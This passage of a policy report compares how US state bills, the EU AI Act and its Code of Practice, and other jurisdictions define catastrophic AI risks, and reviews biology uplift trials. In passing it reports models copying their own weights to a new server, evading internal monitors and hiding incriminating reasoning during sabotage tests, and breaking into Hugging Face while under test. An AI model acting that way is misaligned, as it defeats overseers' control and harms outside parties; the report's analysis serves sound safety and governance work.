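The list also has political advantages. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, although China was not among the countries behind the Seoul statement. The CNAS annotation describes all three items in Biden's order as potential national security risks, and people who dislike most AI regulation may still accept a role for government in national security. Trump revoked that order, but his own Executive Order 14409 of 2026 expands national security oversight of advanced models. The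 Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. People who accept these risks can still disagree about how to address them. Newsom accepted the danger but vetoed SB 1047, and industry groups opposed even its milder successor. Broad appeal also does not show that these are the right risks to list, and experts disagree about loss of control more than about most AI dangers.

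### How serious is each risk?

AI models now have much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic released one of its 2026 models in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. A small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

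It is less clear how much this knowledge helps anyone build a working weapon. A novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and trials of uplift have given mixed results. There is also more evidence for some CBRN categories than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses only biological and chemical weapons, and notes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical weapons. There is little evidence for radiological and nuclear weapons, although Bommasani and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4 helped users in tests to source nuclear-grade uranium.

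Specialized biological tools may deserve more attention than the state laws give them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers research published before December 2025. It describes a competition in which an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion. According to the safety report, no AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish by itself, and models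 were too unreliable for long sequences of steps.

That assessment is now out of date. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity in July 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the top level, Critical. OpenAI defines that level by two conditions, either of which is enough:

- the model can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems;
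- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against well-protected targets from beginning to end.

In 2026, AI models under test broke into outside companies, which shows that their ability to carry out cyberattacks is not confined to laboratory exercises. But this ability is not a measure of how much damage AI has caused so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a security analysis that found an 87 percent rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations in one year, but it considers AI's role in such trends limited and probably secondary to other causes.

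According to the same source, current systems lacked the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server.

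Developers have since become less confident. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. The model is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. GPT-5.6 also stayed below OpenAI's High level for self-improvement.

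On this evidence, cyberattacks are the most immediate of the three risks. Weapons probably have the most direct route to mass deaths, and loss of control is the hardest to quantify.

### A weapon, an act and a condition

The three items are different kinds of thing. A CBRN weapon is a means of doing harm, a cyberattack is an act, and loss of control is a condition a model can be in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reflects this by placing weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A model that has escaped control may do no damage, so the state laws count an escape as a catastrophic risk only when it could lead to mass harm.

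One event can fall under two of these items. If a model broke out of its developer's servers and then shut down a hospital network, killing 55 patients, it would have both evaded control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. This overlap doesn't affect whether the legal trigger is met, since either item is enough. It matters more for counting incidents by type, because two states could classify the same event differently.

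Events that none of the items covers are a bigger problem. Suppose a model gives expert help to a terrorist building a very large conventional bomb, which kills 70 people. The bomb is not a CBRN weapon, and the model has not acted unsupervised or evaded anyone. Chin notes that security specialists sometimes add explosives to the category and call it CBRNE, but the states did not.

The state definitions have a similar gap for human hackers. Biden's order covered models that enable cyber operations, whoever carries them out, while the cyberattack category in the state definitions covers only attacks by unsupervised models. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, people still normally worked with AI in cyber operations, choosing the strategy while models did much of the technical work. The state definitions therefore leave out what was then the best-documented form of the danger,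 unless the model also evades control.

The three risks also need different precautions. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens can stop a malicious user, but it does little about a model that misbehaves on its own, which calls for isolated computers and close monitoring. Cyberattacks require both kinds of protection, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra against harmful cyber actions from either "misuse or misalignment". Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research questions instead of working safeguards. A published framework can therefore cover all three risks and still offer much weaker protection against one.

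### What the list leaves out

A fair objection is that some very large harms would never meet the definition. Chin adds three risks to the usual list: gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Control could be lost gradually, without any system escaping, if banks, armies and government departments handed over one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer take those decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from the active kind, in which a system undermines human oversight. Some researchers also worry about concentration of power, because a few people who planted a hidden objective in a widely used model during its development could influence everything it did. Other researchers expect security measures to prevent this.

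The list also omits discrimination by AI systems and environmental harm from data centers, both of which are happening now. A person who loses a job offer because of biased software might reasonably ask why lawmakers are more concerned with a disaster that has not occurred. The EU's list adds harmful manipulation as a fourth category.

The main argument for a short list is that it is easier to enforce. A developer can test whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and an official can check whether the developer ran the test. Companies already struggle with the few subjects they cover. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 percent. A duty to assess every serious social effect of AI would probably produce longer documents and vaguer promises.

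But a closed statutory list gives companies little reason to look harder for previously unknown risks, since a danger outside the list cannot be a catastrophic risk under the law, however large it is. Most companies in the same study scored close to zero on commitments to look for such risks. Biden's order avoided this problem by introducing its examples with "such as", although that was easier in a reporting rule than it would be in a law that could stop a release.

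Defenders of the short list also argue that other laws can deal with the remaining risks. Bommasani and colleagues note that Colorado had enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of automated decision-making systems, and they left labor and the environmental effects of data centers to separate work. The argument is convincing for discrimination, because a rejected applicant is one identifiable victim of one decision, and a threshold of 50 casualties would not cover their case. Environmental harm depends on where a data center gets its power and water, which permits and pollution rules can address without assessing what its models can do.

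The reply works less well for gradual loss of control and concentration of power, because no comparable body of AI law covers them. But adding them to the list would not help much, because neither needs to involve a single incident, and no test of one model before release could show how dependent a country's institutions will become on it. Lawmakers would need a different kind of rule, perhaps limits on which public decisions officials may delegate. Leaving the rest to other laws also assumes that those laws stay in force, and the Senate draft that would override state AI laws could remove some of them.

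## How do the EU and other countries define the same risks?

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and defines it without specifying a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a list of causes. The separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 lists four risks, roughly the three on the American state list plus harmful manipulation. Few other governments name any of these dangers in binding AI law.

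### How the AI Act classifies a model

The Act sorts models first and turns to particular risks afterwards. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a provider being a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace how a model gets into that class:

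- Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is relative, so it rises as the leading models improve.
- Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which technical tools such as benchmarks can establish.
- The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.
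- The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Only one of the criteria for this decision concerns computing power.

The ten thousand chips would take almost four months to reach the states' threshold but under twelve days to pass the EU's. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall into the class. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or consider tests based on something other than computing power.

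Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The market impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A risk of 30 deaths could therefore qualify when a risk of 60 might not, if only the first could spread at scale.

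A provider in this class must test its model, including with adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

### Does a well-guarded model still count?

Hacker and colleagues argue that even one of the world's most capable models need not count as systemically risky if its safeguards stop almost all misuse. In their view, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and the model must also pose a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Otherwise the law would cover a model with "near-perfect guardrails" that endangers nobody. They accept that the wording of Article 51 seems at first to contradict this reading, because a model needs to meet only one of the article's conditions and high-impact capabilities are one of them.

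Article 52 gives their reading some support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provision lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally presents no systemic risk. That option would make little sense if capability alone determined whether a model presents such a risk.

There is a good practical argument for the literal reading, though. Users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who copies a model can remove them. If strong safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider would also no longer have a legal duty to keep testing them. The Code avoids this problem by including versions of a model with few or no safeguards in what the provider must assess. It also calls for a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything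 the model can do. The provider can then consider safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it still has to assess the risk. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that safeguards should rarely be enough to take a frontier model out of the class.

Lawyers can also disagree about what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law most likely requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Requiring a whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models would exclude almost every risk, including cyberattacks, because older models can also help with them. But if those models only needed to have the underlying ability, almost any risk would qualify, even ordinary false statements, because all of the models generate text.

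On that reading, help with a pathogen is a systemic risk if a frontier model gives an attacker much more of it than an older model would, but discrimination that is equally bad in old and new models is not a systemic risk, however many people it hurts. Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake in the law. They would define systemic risk by the harm and decide separately which companies should carry the duties. They also note that a model can lose its systemic-risk status because better models appear, without becoming any safer.

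### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, and its legal effect is disputed. Hacker and colleagues say that signatories who follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. Schwab and colleagues reply that only harmonized standards published in the EU's Official Journal create that presumption, and that none exists yet for general-purpose models. Both groups agree that a provider may use the Code as evidence of compliance.

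Signatories must assess four "specified" risks for every model in the class:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. This includes making them significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain or use, or significantly increasing the damage they could do.
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code names deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible origins.
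- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

These descriptions are broader than the American ones. Cyber offence, for example, includes a model helping a human gang attack a power grid, which the state definitions leave out. The Code also includes accidents with dangerous materials, and it covers help from a model even when that help is below expert level.

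Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws. Suppose a political group uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters and tell each one a different false story about a candidate, tailored to their personal data. The state definitions do not apply, because nobody dies or loses property. The Code covers this case directly, because it mentions harm to democratic processes, multi-turn conversations, and people who cannot reasonably detect that someone is influencing them. The Code would also cover a model that deceived one central banker into a disastrous decision.

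Manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion. An honest campaign also tries to change the beliefs of a large population, and the Code lists persuasion alongside deception as a means of manipulation. The distinction therefore depends on the word "distortion", which the Code does not define. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used an earlier version of this category as an example of ambiguity that leaves providers wide room for subjective judgment. A provider that wants an easy assessment could test only whether a model tells outright lies, and ignore whether it misleads people with carefully selected facts.

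That second draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination, which the final text dropped from the specified risks. Hacker and colleagues describe the final list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to harms more likely to occur now. They think it favors the extreme dangers too much, because fundamental rights appear only briefly, under manipulation.

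### Looking for risks beyond the list

Signatories must also identify systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes these as risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider first lists possible risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. The provider must consider past incidents, near misses with similar models and any relevant warning from the AI Office.

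The provider then examines each candidate risk against the three elements of the legal definition. It also considers what makes a risk worse, such as how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms and whether anyone could reverse it. The provider must write scenarios for every risk it identifies and run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behavior, whereas a closed list of risks does not require it to search for others.

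The provider initially decides what belongs on its list, but it has less freedom with the four specified risks than with others. It must set measurable capability levels for each specified risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, but it can use other criteria for a risk it found itself if such levels are unsuitable. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges all the risks acceptable, so a company that finds an extra risk gives itself another reason to delay a release. Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or environmental harm will receive much attention in practice.

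Providers also have to build many of the tests themselves. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code names. On average, about 62 percent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31 percent its reliability. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The leading developers have private tests for some of these abilities, but a company new to the field could not meet the Code's requirements with standard benchmarks alone.

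### What a provider must report

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days for general-purpose models. The Code adds deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
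| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The provider must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

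The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss triggers none of these deadlines. The provider may have to revise its safety framework or its report on the model after a near miss, but only if it has reason to think its earlier judgment no longer holds. Schwab and colleagues point out that the AI Office therefore learns of a near miss only through the provider's own assessment of its importance.

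### The hospital error under both systems

The drug-dispensing model whose arithmetic error could kill 60 patients shows how an open standard differs from a closed list. Suppose hospitals in California and France both use it, and that its developer has the strictest duties under both laws.

In California, the developer can leave the error out of its frontier AI framework, even if it thinks the error is quite likely, because none of the listed causes is involved.

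A provider that follows the EU Code has to consider the danger, because it concerns public health and could cause a major accident. The error could also spread widely if many hospitals use software built on the same model. The provider and the AI Office could disagree about whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could argue that older models make more arithmetic mistakes, so the most advanced ones reduce the danger. The AI Office could answer that no hospital would let an older model dispense drugs unchecked, so the danger arises only with models good enough to be trusted. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Act does not settle the question. The provider must at least describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified the risks, so officials can question its reasoning before anyone is hurt.

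If the error then killed patients in France, a signatory would have 10 days to report the first death. If the deaths occurred in California instead, it would probably not have to report them as a critical safety incident.

Like the catch-all in SB 1047, the open standard gives up some certainty to cover disasters its drafters did not foresee. The EU can also revise the Code without amending the Act. The Code's chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. But an open standard depends heavily on officials who can recognize a self-serving risk assessment, so the AI Office's powers and staff are unusually important.

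### EU enforcement as of December 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The new powers let the AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

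The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, Mätzler reported on December 2 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request for information is the mildest of the new powers, far less severe than an order to withdraw a model. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to 2027 and 2028, but those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

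Staffing is a weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models shortly before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. They had also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the Commission has since opened.

Another problem is that reporting deadlines help regulators only if companies treat an event as reportable. This emerged in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

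### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Rules that name these risks are rare outside the United States, China and the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. These were the EU and nineteen countries or territories, including Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched statutes, regulations, official guidance, national strategies and bills. They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing.

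To be included in the study, a document normally had to define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it, but a provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift was enough by itself. Loss of control covered systems that people cannot reliably control, correct or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. CBRN uplift meant AI that significantly increases anyone's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

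Even so, the researchers found only eleven risk-assessment provisions that mention loss of control and eleven that mention CBRN uplift. Cyber risks and fundamental rights each appear in 21, and 15 mention social manipulation or risks to democracy. These figures overlap because some provisions name several risks. They are also a poor measure of how many governments are involved, because one government can write several provisions. Six of the CBRN provisions call for assessment before release. Five of those are in EU documents, and the sixth is in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify testing framework. Five loss-of-control provisions also call for assessment before release, all from the EU.

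Bans are even rarer, with one of 127 prohibitions concerning CBRN weapons and none concerning offensive cyber capability. Several documents restrict loss of control but describe it very differently. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales refers to kill switches and limits on self-replication, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Under the EU Code, a provider should not proceed when the risk is unacceptable. These four thresholds all differ, so a developer could not use one test to satisfy them all.

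Despite these low numbers, ordinary criminal law in the other countries usually forbids making chemical weapons by any method, including with a chatbot's help. The study also left out defense and national security rules, which may contain other restrictions. The other countries lack a duty on developers to check their models beforehand, which is hard for a government to impose when every frontier developer is based abroad. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law, and among the twenty, only the EU has a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

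### South Korea and its neighbors

Schwab and colleagues identify South Korea as the only jurisdiction in their sample to have imposed binding duties on general-purpose AI providers through its own legislation, since France and Germany rely on EU law. South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and its implementing decree set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American states. A model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be in the EU's strictest class but falls outside Korea's.

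Korea's Framework Act does not name CBRN weapons or loss of control. Its risk-assessment duties refer to broader concerns such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. These duties could still cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen, since that threatens public health. But unlike the EU Code, the Act does not direct developers to test whether their models can help people make weapons.

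Taiwan's 2026 risk framework includes CBRN dangers among fifteen areas that government authorities must classify, but it is guidance and assigns the work to officials instead of developers. Japan also relies on guidance, some of it in government purchasing rules that suppliers have strong commercial reasons to follow. China is outside the study because it hosts frontier developers. It joined the Bletchley Declaration, which places no legal duty on any company.

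Korea's AI legislation also lacks a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under separate guidelines, financial companies should report an AI incident at once if it might escalate into systemic risk (in the financial sense), even before any harm occurs. This goes further than the EU's treatment of near misses, but the guidelines are voluntary and cover one industry. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice for operators of models above the computing threshold, which may close part of the gap.

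## When does a model's help with a weapon count?

Textbooks, search engines and teachers give people knowledge that could be useful in making a CBRN weapon, so a law about AI models needs a way to separate help that matters from help that anyone can get. The test in California's vetoed SB 1047 was the result of the help. In SB 53 it is the quality of the help, and in the federal FRONTIER Act bill it is whether the help is available elsewhere. New York and Illinois use SB 53's wording.

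### Three ways to draw the line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered cases where a model caused or materially enabled "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon that led to mass casualties. The bill set no minimum level of help. If a group could not have built its weapon without a model to translate foreign papers and organize its work, the model probably enabled the attack, even though neither task requires expertise in weapons. Before release, the developer would have had to test for this danger and conclude that the risk was not unreasonable. The weapons provision counted only casualties, so it would not have covered a radiological attack that hurt nobody but left a business district unusable, though the bill's catch-all provision might have.

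An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to a measurable standard. It covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD analysis*. This is a test of uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The final bill left the phrase out.

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the model must provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of the weapon. The act does not define "expert-level", which could mean at least three things:

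- it takes an expert's knowledge to give the help;
- the help is useful even to someone who is already an expert;
- the help lets a beginner do something that normally takes an expert.

A model might point out an elementary mistake that has stalled a beginner's project. Any second-year student could have given this help without expert knowledge, and it would be useless to an expert, but it might be what lets the beginner succeed. The term "expert-level" is best read as covering help that takes expert knowledge to give, because it describes the assistance and not the person who receives it. On that reading, pointing out the beginner's mistake would not count.

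A developer could therefore leave this danger out of its framework if it showed that its model's help falls short of an expert's. The obvious gap is ordinary help in large amounts. A year of routine help from a model could matter more to a small group than one brilliant answer, even if no single piece of that help was expert-level. Advice on stealing a finished weapon might also not count, since theft is neither creation nor release.

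The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the expert standard. It covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN weapon or a cyber weapon, which it adds to the list. An elementary but unpublished tip could count if it materially contributed to the harm, while excellent teaching of a published method might not. The developer would have to show that the public can get the same help elsewhere. This is fairly easy for a fact but hard for coaching, because few chemistry tutors would continue once they understood what the student was making.

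### When the information is already public

All three texts exclude information that people can already find, but they compare the model's output with different sources. SB 53 does not count other foundation models as public sources. If it did, and one company released a model that gave a dangerous answer available nowhere else, a rival could then train a model that gave the same answer and treat the risk as excluded. A single careless release would lower the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already use frameworks in which they measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

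SB 1047 was less strict about which sources could make information public. It ruled out only "covered" models, those above its computing and cost thresholds, so an answer from a smaller model could have counted. SB 53 rules out foundation models of every size, including those that anyone can download and run. The drawback is that if a downloadable model already gives the answer, a filter on a frontier model may stop only people who don't know about the downloadable one. The frontier model's developer could not use the exclusion for public information in that case, but it could still argue that its own model would not "materially contribute" to an attack.

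SB 1047 also required that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information. In *My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant feared that developers could be liable for public information that an ordinary person would not know. Another replied that the exclusion depended on what such a person could access, which fits the text better. SB 53 avoids the dispute because it omits this requirement. The omission helps developers because a paper in a specialist journal is publicly accessible even if few people could find or understand it.

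The federal bill has two tests of public availability, and they do not match. Its exclusion copies California's, so it ignores what other foundation models make available, but its main clause, on assistance that is "not publicly available", does not say to ignore them. A developer could argue that help is publicly available once a rival's chatbot gives it to anyone who asks. The main clause would then not be met, and a court would not need to consider the exclusion. A court could answer that this reading makes it pointless for the exclusion to ignore other models. Congress could settle the matter by adding California's words about foundation models to the main clause.

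None of the texts addresses the case where somebody copies a chatbot's answer onto a website. A literal reading favors the developer because the website is not a foundation model, but under that reading dangerous information could count as public because a model's own output was posted online.

### Facts that nobody had put together

The exclusion is hardest to apply when the facts are all public but nobody has assembled them. A weapon-maker might need dozens of these facts, each from a different paper. If a model collects them and puts them in order, its developer can truthfully say that every fact in the answer was already public.

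Under SB 53 that should not be enough, because the information must be public in a "substantially similar form", and a scattered set of papers is not similar in form to a finished plan. The act's history supports this reading. Although legislators added the exclusion to meet opponents' concerns, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the danger of biological weapons partly to models' ability to combine expertise from different fields and present it accessibly. It describes an exercise at MIT in which students spent an hour using several chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on how to proceed. Legislators probably did not mean to exempt this ability to combine expertise, since it was one of their concerns.

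SB 1047 was less clear, because its exclusion depended on whether an ordinary person could get the information and did not mention the form the information took. The developer could have pointed to each paper separately. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the developer would have a weaker case, because putting the facts together is a form of assistance, and by assumption nobody else has provided it.

The exclusion also applies only to information. If a model works out from a user's notes and photographs why their experiment failed, no earlier publication could contain that diagnosis. A model that operates laboratory equipment by itself is doing work for the user as well as informing them.

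### What is a weapon?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill leave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons undefined. This hardly matters for a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb, but it matters more if an attacker releases a toxic industrial chemical from a factory's storage tank, because the factory never made the chemical as a weapon.

Under federal criminal law, the answer would depend largely on purpose. Title 18 of the US Code treats a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The chemical in the tank would become a weapon once someone meant to poison people with it. Similarly, the federal biological weapons offense covers developing or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, but not for protective work,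 genuine research or other peaceful purposes. California's criminal law leads to a similar result for the tank. The state's code, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), treats the deliberate release of a hazardous industrial chemical as use of a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends harm and certain other conditions are met.

These definitions would not solve every problem. The federal ones set no minimum scale, although SB 53's own harm threshold supplies one. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals where a romantic rival would touch them, so courts may keep to the ordinary meaning of "weapon" in minor cases.

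A definition based on purpose is also more useful after an attack than before one. Prosecutors can investigate what a particular person meant to do, but a developer testing an unreleased model has no particular user to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask a chatbot the same question, even though federal law would treat their work very differently.

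### What uplift trials measure

Researchers test how much a model helps by giving some people access to it and comparing them with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for producing a dangerous virus but involved only a harmless one. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative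 on its advisory board, but the Forum had no authority over the design.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but does little to rule out a moderate one.

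A computer-based trial found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and about 17 percent with AI. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four test sets that experts had taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

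Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other companies. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

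None of these results directly measures whether a model's help is "expert-level". Uplift compares two groups of people, while "expert-level" describes a position on a scale of skill. A model that raised a group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 would provide fourfold uplift, but the group would still almost always fail. Flawless advice to a leading virologist would be expert-level but provide no uplift if she already knew it.

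The result also depends on the users. Novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could remove part of the difficulty, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills and that a would-be attacker's inexperience is therefore weak protection.

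Uplift is better evidence for a different part of SB 53's definition, the requirement that the model "materially contribute" to mass harm. A model whose excellent answers made no difference to anyone's success could hardly meet that requirement. Even so, uplift is only a rough guide to the risk of harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

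### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

SB 53 leaves large frontier developers to fill the gap with capability thresholds of their own, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one company does so. It uses the same framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

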